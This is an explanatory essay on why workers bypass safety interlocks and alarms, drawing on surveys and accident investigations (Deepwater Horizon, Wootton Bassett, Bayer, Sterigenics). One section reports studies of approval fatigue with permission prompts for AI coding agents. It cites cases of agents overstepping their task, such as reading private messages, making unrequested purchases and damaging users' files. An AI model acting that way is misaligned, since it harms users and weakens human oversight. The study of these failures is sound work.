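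Much of the evidence supports him. Bypasses are concentrated in tasks that the safeguard obstructs, and compliance falls as it becomes more burdensome. In a few of the German cases, people spent up to three hours on a bypass, which is hard to explain as carelessness. Few people reported thrill-seeking as a motive. Only 3% of the German operators saw bypassing as a sporting challenge, and none of the practitioners in Quebec marked the excitement of taking a risk as an incentive.

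A worker can have a reason to bypass a safeguard without having weighed that reason against the danger. According to DGUV's report, people seldom weigh the risks of a task they do often. Habit would help explain why workers so often left a safeguard bypassed after finishing the task, although doing so also meant they didn't have to disable it again next time.

Bypassing a safeguard also may not bring the benefit operators give as their reason. Several operators of machining centres complained that the safeguard blocked their view, even on machines with a safe way to do the work. DGUV's report describes this complaint as hard to understand, because coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece whether the door is open or closed. These operators may have wanted something else or become used to an open door.

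Ignorance also contributes to bypassing. About 58% of respondents were unclear about the legal consequences of bypassing and how their firm would respond. Operators cleared faults in the work themselves in 94% of cases, although only 36% had training for it. And 5% of operators did not know that their machine had a bypassed safeguard, so they can't have chosen the bypass, even if they may have gained from it.

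Even a well-informed operator would face an awkward trade-off. In the jam example, the bypass saves 100,000 × 3 minutes, or 5,000 hours, for each injury, nearly three years of one person's working time. Some people might accept a cut finger in exchange for that much time, but few would accept the loss of a hand. The operator who takes the risk may not benefit from the time saved, either. In the German cases, 83% of operators thought the bypass benefited the firm. An hourly worker who clears jams faster may have to keep up a higher output for the same pay.

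The claim that bypassing is rational applies best to how it starts. Operators respond to real obstacles, and those obstacles largely determine which safeguard they disable and for which task. Habit and a mistaken sense of safety then help keep the bypass in place. Better training could correct the operator's estimate of the risk in the jam example, but the operator would still lose 36 minutes a shift by following the rule. Training also would not make it possible to polish the part in the lathe's slow setting mode.

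## False alarms and repeated permission prompts

Operators may also bypass a safeguard because it goes off too often. A nuisance trip is a stop or alarm when there is no danger. For example, a metal chip breaks the beam of a light curtain, or vibration shifts a door switch by a millimetre, and the machine stops although nobody is near it. Restarting takes time, which gives the operator the same motive to bypass the safeguard as a slow guard does. The operator also learns that most stops are false alarms, and may still assume this when a colleague's hand is inside the machine.

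### Why an accurate detector is usually wrong

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose that danger is present in 1 check out of 1,000, that the detector catches 99% of dangers, and that it gives a false alarm in 2% of safe checks. In 100,000 checks,

- danger is present in 100, and the detector sounds in 99 of them
- there is no danger in 99,900, and the detector sounds in 1,998 of them.

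The operator hears 2,097 alarms, of which 99 are real:

99 ÷ (99 + 1,998) ≈ 4.7%, or about 1 in 21.

This happens because safe checks outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small percentage of them produces a lot of alarms. If *p* is the share of checks in which danger is present, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

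Better detection barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught every danger would give 100 real alarms out of 2,098. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would help much more, since about one alarm in three would then be real. Making the plant safer lowers the share. If danger were present in only 1 check in 10,000, about 1 alarm in 200 would be real with the same detector.

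Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors set to very strict thresholds commonly have a low share of true warnings. A designer can raise the threshold further, but the detector will then miss more real dangers.

The detector in the example stays silent in 97,903 checks and misses a danger in only one of them, so its silence is very good evidence of safety. But operators notice the alarms rather than the silence, and there is a 38% chance that an operator's first twenty alarms will all be false.

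### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested how people respond when only some alarms are true (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 1995). About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true, so if half the alarms were true, they answered about half. The remaining 10% or so answered every alarm or none.

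Answering alarms only as often as they are true is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell the true alarms from the false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm makes the right decision 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). A better strategy is to decide whether a real danger would be serious enough to justify the wasted responses, and then either answer every alarm or switch the alarm off.

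In the 1-in-21 example, an operator who matched their response rate to the share of true alarms would answer about 5% of all alarms, and so would act on only about 5 of the 99 dangers the detector finds out of every 100. This estimate extrapolates from laboratory results, and real operators can often do better by glancing at a gauge before deciding whether to respond. They may also respond late, since Getty and colleagues found that people reacted more slowly when few of the warnings were true.

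### Smoke alarms and hospital monitors

The participants in these experiments could ignore an alarm but had no reason to dismantle it, so household smoke alarms give better evidence about bypassing. The two common types are ionisation and photoelectric, and the ionisation type is more prone to nuisance alarms, often from cooking. In *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*, Mueller, Sidman and colleagues (2008) installed one type or the other, chosen at random, in 761 households in Washington State.

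*Not all smoke alarms created equal* (University of Washington, 2008) reports that after nine months, 20% of the ionisation alarms did not work, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones. The most common cause was a removed or disconnected battery. Homes received one type or the other at random, so people presumably took batteries for other uses equally often from both. Nuisance alarms are therefore the most likely explanation for most of the difference.

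Another, longer randomised trial, *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?* (2011), covered 628 rural homes in Iowa. After 42 months, nuisance alarms were again part of the reason some alarms no longer worked. The researchers suggested photoelectric alarms for the position nearest the kitchen, even though they cost more.

A person who takes the battery out of a smoke alarm to quiet it while frying an egg may then go months without a working alarm. Similarly, the German operators disabled a guard switch to set up the machine and left it disabled during automatic running.

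*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of the alarms from patient monitors in intensive care were false. Nurses had to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms a day for each patient, or one every four to ten minutes. Some nurses ignored alarms or inappropriately turned them off. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the US Food and Drug Administration have attributed deaths to this "alarm fatigue".

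### The inhibited alarms on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig about 40 miles off Louisiana, killing 11 of the 126 people aboard. The crew had altered the rig's alarm system to avoid false alarms, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion* (2011).

The rig had gas detectors in places such as the drill floor and the engine rooms' air intakes. When a detector found gas, an alarm went off at a control panel on the bridge and at two other control stations. The people on watch were supposed to acknowledge it and send someone to investigate. To warn everyone on board, they had to sound the general alarm by hand.

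The oil rig's chief electronics technician testified that it was standard practice to set a number of detectors to "inhibited". An inhibited detector still reported gas to the control panel, but no alarm sounded, so a false alarm would not wake sleeping crew members. PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion technician says* reports that he said the system had been like this for a year.

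Transocean, the rig's owner, rejected the charge. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on gulf rig disabled before oil spill*, it said that the alarms worked, that nobody had bypassed them, and that a person on the bridge sounded the general alarm only when conditions required it. It also said that too many false alarms can be a safety risk. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, from the maritime news site gCaptain, also defends the practice. Crews inhibit detectors in places like welding shops, where smoke is normal, or cabins, where shower steam can trigger them, but the bridge still sees the alarm.

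This defence is partly reasonable, since someone woken three nights in a row by alarms set off by shower steam will probably respond more slowly on the fourth. But inhibiting the detectors made everyone else depend on the few people on watch, and Transocean had not prepared those people for that. Several gas alarms reached the bridge during the blowout. The crew did not sound the general alarm after two detectors had gone off, although their own procedures required it. The Coast Guard thinks the presence of visiting BP and Transocean executives may have contributed to this failure.

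Nobody on the bridge shut down the engines either, although gas drawn into a running engine can explode. The detectors in the air intakes could not shut them down automatically, and the crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to do it by hand. The Coast Guard concluded that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

It is hard to blame any of the deaths on the inhibited detectors, because the people on watch knew about the gas and the first explosion came very soon after the first alarms. The investigators believe that the crew on the drill floor were fatally injured in the initial explosions, so a general alarm would have had to sound almost at once to save them.

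There were other signs that the crew had stopped paying attention to warnings. During an audit for BP seven months earlier, the driller and assistant driller on duty did not know that the alarm panel in the drillers' cabin was showing a fire alarm, several faults and an override. Fire drills took place at the same time on the same day every week, and the Coast Guard suspected that this routine had made the crew complacent.

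The crew had also bypassed a system meant to cut electrical power if the ventilation safeguards failed and gas might reach a source of sparks. The chief electrician had heard that the system had been "in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet ran this way. The Coast Guard gives no motive, so the bypass may have been unrelated to false alarms.

### Permission prompts in AI coding agents

An AI coding agent uses a language model to write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Because it may delete the wrong files, publish a password or work around a restriction, many agents ask for permission before they act and run the command only if the developer approves it. A permission prompt is a kind of interlock in which the safe condition is a person's consent.

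Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's agent, used to ask for permission by default before every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). These prompts are worse than the detector in the earlier example because they appear whether or not anything looks wrong. In the formula, *d* and *f* are both 100%, so the share of prompts that matter is *p*. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, the developer has to approve 999 harmless commands for each one they should refuse.

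Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point either switched the checks off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Nearly half of those who run Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run practically anything.

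If 97% of permission requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate does not show that users are careless. Testing whether people read the prompts requires inserting a request they ought to refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were in a general coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

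The fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from fatigue, although the testers who reached fifty prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command early on. Many may have brought the habit from their everyday work, and they had little to lose in a test environment. Developers whose own files were at risk might well have looked harder, so 13.6% is probably a low estimate of what people catch in real work, though the true figure would have to be much higher to close the gap with 89%.

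Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting a task. A plan takes a minute to read and determines the next hour's work, whereas a single command is usually one of hundreds. The two rejection rates don't measure attention alone, because a developer can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a simpler design. Still, the large difference between 39% and 3% suggests that people use their judgement when the question seems worth it.

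### Independent studies of approval fatigue

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Independent researchers studied the same problem in 2026, mostly by asking developers what they do.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

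But 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These answers are hard to reconcile with the testers who approved a clearly dangerous command. To some degree, developers probably both behave differently on their own projects and overestimate how carefully they read. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people also said they adjusted how closely they checked to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, so people who checked less were not always trusting it blindly.

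For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Rates for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. The overall rate was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who review code carefully can therefore still miss a harmful command, because deleting a database, for example, leaves no trace in the code.

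Developers who knew about the risks did not report taking more care. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also see more prompts, but most of the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers whose software could injure someone if it failed also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. These self-reports can't establish cause, but they give little support to the idea that warning people about the risk will make them read the prompts.

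### An experiment with fewer prompts

If repeated prompts wear people out, asking less often should lead them to refuse more of the requests they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) partly tests this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

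One group decided whether to approve or refuse each action. For a second group, a model handled some actions automatically and left 10 for people to decide, including all 7 that went too far. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| Who decided | Average prompts | Prompted overreach actions that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 40% |
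| A model, with the user deciding the rest | 10.0 | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 67% |

The second group saw fewer prompts, and 7 in 10 of them should have been refused, compared with 7 in 18 for the first group. The second group approved slightly more, though Yan did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. It would be expected to approve less if people adjusted to the reliability of prompts as they do with alarms. The sessions lasted about eleven minutes, which is probably too short to tire people or teach them how often a prompt matters.

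More surprisingly, the third group approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. These participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Part of the difference between the groups arose because participants who chose "never" did not see those prompts, which left more permissive people to answer them. But that can't explain all of it, because even with the automatic refusals included, the third group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the first group. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel that they have already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

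This experiment counts any action beyond the task as overreach, including some that many people would welcome, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. In the first group, 88% allowed that call, and excluding it lowers the group's approval rate from 40% to 32%.

### When the prompt doesn't contain the answer

Some prompts leave out information that even a rested, attentive user would need to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the agent had been running with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a prompt may ask for permission to run a setup script without showing its contents, so a developer who approves it allows whatever commands the script contains.

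The 80 cases make up 28% of the reports, about the same as the share of Claude Code sessions that start with checks off, so they don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than asking for permission. This comparison is rough because the reports also cover other agents. Calculating risk from such a count would require knowing how much work people do in each mode.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show only the bare command on a single line. Plans and side-by-side comparisons of changes give the user far more information, which may also help explain the 39% rejection rate for plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected such comparisons of code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny.

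### What fewer interruptions gain and lose

In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Most actions now go ahead without a prompt, which saves time. Anthropic reports that business users of this mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), although teams that were already fast may have adopted it first.

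Fewer prompts also remove a reason to turn off all the checks. A developer who faces hundreds of prompts a day can save a lot of time by doing so, but then nothing stops the rare dangerous command. Gusto, a payroll company and Anthropic customer, adopted the new mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off.

It is less certain that fewer prompts make reviewers more attentive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. In the second system, the reviewer is tired by the three-hundredth approval and keeps clicking. This is plausible, and the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits it, but the paper models the problem without testing it on people. In Yan's experiment, cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 brought no visible improvement.

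With fewer prompts, developers also see less of what the agent is doing. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can observe, and one interviewee struggled to follow the work when only the final result was visible. A developer may also know that a harmless-looking action is wrong for a particular project. Reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately when they labelled 125 actions by risk, so no single list of actions that should trigger a prompt will suit everyone.

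Inhibiting the detectors on Deepwater Horizon let the crew sleep better, but it made their safety depend on whether the few people who still saw the alarms knew what to do. Similarly, when there are fewer prompts, each remaining decision matters more.

Several companies now try to ask people only about the decisions that matter most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. It also describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some risky tasks. Anthropic still advises developers to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

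Firms can check whether reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Planting errors is the equivalent of a proof test on a trip, and it may also make the prompts more worth reading. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and a firm plants a bad one in every 50, the share that reviewers should refuse rises from 0.1% to 2.1%.

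## How supervisors and production targets make bypassing normal

When an operator bypasses a guard to clear jams, colleagues nearby can usually see that the machine restarts sooner and that nobody gets hurt, and some of them start doing the same. A new operator who learns the job from them may never see anyone clear a jam with the guard working. Manufacturers' staff sometimes set the same example. In the later German survey by DGUV, 21.3% of respondents had known a manufacturer's staff to bypass a safeguard while installing or servicing a machine. In several cases the fitters had told the customer's workers how to do it.

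A production target can then make bypassing the interlock more or less compulsory. In the earlier example of a machine that jams twelve times a shift, an operator who leaves the interlock working spends 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift clearing jams, which leaves 432 minutes for production. An operator who bypasses it spends 12 minutes on jams and has 468 minutes, about 8% more. If a manager looks only at output and sets the next target at what the faster operators achieve, anyone who follows the rule will miss that target by about 8%, whether or not the manager knows about the bypass.

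### Rasmussen's model of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this process in general terms in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work inside a space with three limits. If the work costs too much, the firm fails. If it takes too much effort, people can't or won't keep it up. If it becomes too dangerous, there is an accident.

Inside these limits, people have some freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small variations. Rasmussen compared this to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But the variations drift in one direction, because managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier methods. Both pressures move work away from the limits on cost and effort, and so towards the limit of safety. A safety campaign pushes work back from that limit only while the campaign lasts.

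People seldom notice how close they are to that limit, because a well-protected plant has several safeguards against the same accident. Suppose an accident happens only if three independent safeguards all fail, and each fails one time in 10 when needed. All three will fail together one time in 1,000. If one crew bypasses a safeguard, the figure becomes one in 100. If another department drops a second one for its own reasons, it becomes one in 10. On most days neither group sees any effect, and each may be unaware of what the other did.

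The model is a way of picturing accidents rather than a tested law. Nobody knows in advance exactly where the limit of safety lies, so after any accident it is easy to claim that the work had drifted past it. Evidence of drift has to show that practice changed before the accident, and in which direction.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar change at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed with rubber rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings, which the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage, judged that the seal still had enough safety margin, and approved further flights. The damage recurred, sometimes worse than before, but each safe return seemed to support the previous decision. In January 1986, Challenger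 took off in unusually cold weather, a seal failed, and all seven people aboard died.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes part of the standard for judging the next one. People in the group no longer see anything unusual in practices that might alarm an outsider.

The NASA engineers followed their organisation's procedures and documented their reasoning, whereas an operator who disables an interlock usually knows that a rule forbids it. Vaughan also rejected the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Her account still helps to explain how a whole crew can come to see a forbidden act as ordinary.

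### What superiors know

In the DGUV survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a bypass that a superior had been aware of, in their own firm or one they supervised. Only 16.9% could say that this had not happened. The two groups gave very different answers to other questions:

| | Superior tolerated bypassing | Superior did not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a bypassed safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently bypassed safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
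| Respondents reporting an accident after a bypass | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV takes this as a sign of managers' huge influence. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French summary of the survey, the link between tolerance and accidents is statistically significant. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the link does not show that tolerance causes the bypasses or the accidents.

Survey respondents reported whether a superior had known about a bypass, and DGUV counts that knowledge as tolerance. This would include a manager who discovered a bypass and had it removed the same day.

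Frequent bypassing also makes it more likely that a superior will find out. Suppose a superior has a one in ten chance of noticing each bypass. The chance of noticing at least one is then 41% in a firm with five bypasses and 88% in a firm with twenty. The firm with more bypasses would look more tolerant even if its managers were just as strict. An accident has a similar effect, because whoever investigates it will probably find the bypass and tell a manager.

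Firm size could be a common cause. In small firms, 59.1% of respondents knew of a bypass that a manager was aware of, compared with 45% in large ones, and small firms also had more bypassed machines. But size can't explain the whole difference. A rough calculation from the published shares suggests that, if only size mattered, the "tolerated" group would have about 28% of machines affected. Even if everyone in the other group worked for a large firm, that group would have 23.1%, so the gap would be about five percentage points and not ten. (The survey's figures on size are not entirely reliable. DGUV states that all the respondents who found bypassing at least sometimes tolerable, 18.6% of the total, came from small firms, but only 14% of respondents did.)

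Finally, some respondents supervise many firms, so they have had more chances to come across both a tolerant manager and an accident, even if the two were at different firms.

Even so, tolerance probably encourages bypassing. In McKenna's experiments, one other person's example changed how many people followed a safety warning, and a supervisor's example should count for at least as much as a stranger's. We can't tell from the survey how much of the gap is due to tolerance. Stefan Otto, who ran the survey, told EUROGIP that superiors are the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to manipulate.

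### The steam train at Wootton Bassett

Accident investigations can show who knew about a bypass and when. One of the most detailed is *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). On 7 March 2015, a steam-hauled charter train from Bristol passed a red signal and stopped across a junction. Nobody was hurt, but a passenger train from Swansea had cleared the junction 44 seconds before the steam train reached the signal.

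The locomotive, Tangmere, was built in 1947 but had two modern safeguards. One sounds a horn when the train approaches a caution signal or certain speed restrictions, and applies the brakes unless the driver acknowledges the warning within 2.7 seconds. The other applies the brakes if the train passes a red signal or approaches it too fast.

After a missed warning, the driver has to let the train stop and then call the signaller. A steam train takes a long time to get moving again, and the trains behind it have to wait. Tangmere's drivers missed warnings fairly often because they had trouble hearing the horn. Industry guidance is that an alarm should be at least 15 decibels louder than its surroundings. The horn was specified at 90 to 95 decibels, but RAIB measured background noise of up to 91 decibels in the cab of another working steam locomotive, and West Coast Railways, which operated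 the train, found much the same on Tangmere. A careful driver could therefore miss a warning, and the stop that followed must have felt much like a nuisance trip, although the warning was real.

On the day of the overrun, the driver had his head out of the side window because steam and smoke obscured his view. He took 4.1 seconds to acknowledge a warning about a temporary speed limit, and the brakes came on. He signalled to the fireman, who overrode them. Meanwhile, the driver missed a yellow signal warning that the next one would be red.

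The override had also disabled the second safeguard, which neither man fully understood. When the train approached the red signal too fast, this system sent a brake command, but the brakes did not apply. RAIB calculated that if the system had been working, the train would still have passed the signal but would have stopped clear of the Swansea train's line.

Some witnesses denied that overriding the brakes was accepted practice. Others' estimates ranged from two or three times in several years to virtually every journey. The locomotive's data recorder provides firmer evidence. Crews had overridden the brakes in passenger service on two of the three earlier main-line days for which recordings were available. It had also happened twice in a depot earlier on 7 March, with a different driver. RAIB concluded that the practice had almost certainly become accepted among some of Tangmere's crews.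 Three days is a small sample, though, and nobody could say why the company had kept those particular recordings. It may have kept them because it had doubts about the crews.

Operations managers had known for years that the horn was hard to hear. The maintenance company moved it closer to the driver in 2013, but this did not solve the problem. The managers probably did not know about the bypassing, because the company did not routinely analyse its recordings. RAIB thinks that routine analysis would have revealed at least some of the cases.

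The locomotive's history fits Rasmussen's model well. The firm that approved its safety equipment in 2003 accepted an override within the crew's reach, noting that the override had a seal and that an inspector normally travelled in the cab. West Coast Railways later stopped sending an inspector on every trip, because its drivers were experienced. Staff sometimes had legitimate reasons to break the seal, and eventually nobody investigated a missing one. Neither change caused an immediate problem, but after both, there was little to stop a crew from using the override or to show that they had.

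### Five degrees short at Bayer CropScience

Habitual bypassing can also hide how far conditions have changed. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes such a case at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia.

The plant disposed of leftover methomyl, an insecticide, by feeding it into a tank of hot solvent. Methomyl releases heat as it decomposes. If the solvent is hot enough, the methomyl decomposes about as fast as it is added, but in cooler solvent it accumulates, and a large amount may then react at once. An interlock therefore kept the feed valve closed until the solvent reached a minimum temperature.

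In the operators' experience, the heater could not quite get the solvent to that temperature. Some of them bypassed the interlock during startups, began feeding methomyl when the solvent was about five degrees too cool, and let the heat of the reaction warm it the rest of the way. In Reason's terms, this was a situational violation, because the equipment did not let them follow the procedure.

The team that reviewed the plant's hazards in 2005 was apparently unaware of the problem. It assumed that the interlocks were always active, so it did not ask anyone to fix the heater. As with the German machine tools, the bypass had hidden a fault from the people who could have dealt with it. CSB also notes that the team knew operators could change settings in the old control system without authorisation, but did not recommend tighter control. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) records the board's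 later recommendation that Bayer's hazard reviews specifically examine the risk of intentional bypassing.

In August 2008, the unit was restarting after a long shutdown with a new tank and an unfamiliar control system. Equipment kept failing, and many of the staff had been working 60 to 70 hours a week. Managers had set no specific deadline, but stocks of methomyl were running down, demand for the pesticide that Bayer made from it was high, and the staff knew how much the business depended on it. Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* describes this as pressure to resume production, which people can feel without a deadline when they see stocks shrinking.

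This time the operators did not fill the tank with solvent or heat it before starting. They bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left a second interlock bypassed. The feed began at about four in the morning. Fourteen hours later, the liquid was at 60 to 65°C instead of about 135°C. Because of faults earlier in the process, the feed also contained up to 40% methomyl, nearly twice the usual amount. The operators believed it contained little or none.

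The tank exploded at 10:33 that night, killing two workers who had gone to find out why the pressure was rising. Eight other people were treated for possible chemical exposure. Debris struck the shield around a nearby tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984, but did not damage that tank.

The old habit explains only part of what went wrong. Starting five degrees short with a tank of hot solvent is very different from starting about seventy degrees short with a nearly empty tank, but the interlock blocks the feed the same way in both cases. Operators who had learned they could safely ignore the interlock when the solvent was slightly too cool got no separate warning when the solvent was far too cold.

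The shift also had no supervisor who might have noticed. Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer had abolished the first-line supervisors who worked alongside each team. The technical advisers who took over part of the role worked days and did not check the operators' work in the same way. West Coast Railways had made a similar change when it stopped sending inspectors on every steam train.

### A supervisor's permission at Sterigenics

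A supervisor who is present may also approve the bypass. CSB's *Sterigenics* (2006) describes an explosion at a plant in Ontario, California, that sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a toxic and explosive gas.

At the end of each cycle, a computer removed about 60% of the gas from the sterilising chamber, then flushed out the rest in several stages before anyone could open the door. The flushing was essential because opening the door sent the remaining air to a pollution-control unit with an open flame.

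On 19 August 2004, a chamber had been out of production since the early hours because of a suspected fault. Technicians found nothing wrong and finished with a test that used 125 pounds of gas but no products. They were eager to get the chamber back into use, so they asked the maintenance supervisor for permission to skip the flushing, which would have delayed them. He authorised the override.

When a technician opened the door slightly, gas reached the flame. The fire travelled back through the duct and ignited about 50 pounds of ethylene oxide in the chamber. Flying glass injured four people in the control room, and the accident disrupted the plant's operations for nine months. Three to seven people normally worked around the chambers, but by luck nobody was there.

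The supervisor gave permission, but nothing replaced the missing protection, so this was not an authorised bypass in the sense used earlier. He and the technicians thought they were safe because they believed that flushing only removed gas the products had absorbed, so an empty chamber would not need it. Of the ten employees CSB interviewed, only managers and senior engineers knew otherwise. No instrument measured the gas in the chamber, so the technicians could not have checked.

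CSB describes a single decision by the maintenance staff, which is not evidence of drift. The company's response to earlier warnings is closer to what Vaughan found at NASA. After a 1997 explosion at a sister plant in nearby Vernon, the owner at the time recommended improvements at all its plants, including monitoring of the chambers. Officials decided that the Ontario plant was too different to have the same accident and did not examine it rigorously. It then ran for almost seven years without an explosion, which would have seemed to confirm their decision.

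### Whether blaming the system excuses individuals

Explanations based on pressure and drift may seem to excuse people too easily. The driver of Tangmere had more than fifty years' railway experience, had correctly answered test questions about what to do after a missed warning, and had attended a safety briefing two days before the overrun. Nobody ordered him to keep going. One witness thought that crews at other steam operators also overrode their brakes, but RAIB found no other evidence of this, and those crews presumably disliked delays just as much.

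The driver was responsible for knowingly breaking the rule, whatever his colleagues did, but this does not settle how to prevent the next overrun. One way to approach that question is to apply the substitution test, which Reason helped to popularise, and consider whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. On Tangmere, other people had done the same hours earlier. Replacing the driver would not have made the horn louder or put an inspector back in the cab. Seven months later, a fireman working for the same company overrode a brake application on a different locomotive near Doncaster to save time.

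The substitution test is a poor guide to guilt, however, because people pass it more easily as a bad practice becomes more common. If every crew overrode the brakes, they would all pass. The test is more useful for judging whether removing one person would change anything, but it doesn't show whether punishment would deter the others.

Responsibility also depends on what people knew and what else they could have done. At Sterigenics, the supervisor believed the chamber was safe. The board's lead investigator, Randy McClure, criticised the company for giving the supervisor authority to override safety controls without making sure he understood the dangers, according to EHS Today. Criticising the company seems fairer than blaming the supervisor alone, although he could have asked an engineer first.

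The Bayer operators are a harder case because their written procedure repeatedly warned about high concentrations of methomyl. But the document was more than 1,000 pages long, many of them did not rely on it, and the operators had already learned from the faulty heater that they couldn't always follow it. These problems partly excuse their habit of starting five degrees short, but they are a much weaker excuse for starting without hot solvent.

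Blaming the system can excuse managers as well. RAIB attributes many of the failings at West Coast Railways to a weak safety culture, but that term can obscure the fact that particular managers decided to stop sending inspectors on every trip and not to check the recordings routinely. Managers also had years to deal with the horn before the driver had to decide, in a few seconds, whether to let his train stop. RAIB also cites an adjudicator's finding, from the year before the overrun, that the company's chairman had given staff an instruction that effectively breached its legal duty to cooperate with other operators on safety.

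## The disabled protections at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of one of its turbines. Investigators have since rejected most of the best-known account, in which the operators were so keen to finish the test that they switched off the safety systems that would have saved the reactor. If that account were true, Chernobyl would be the worst known result of a bypass.

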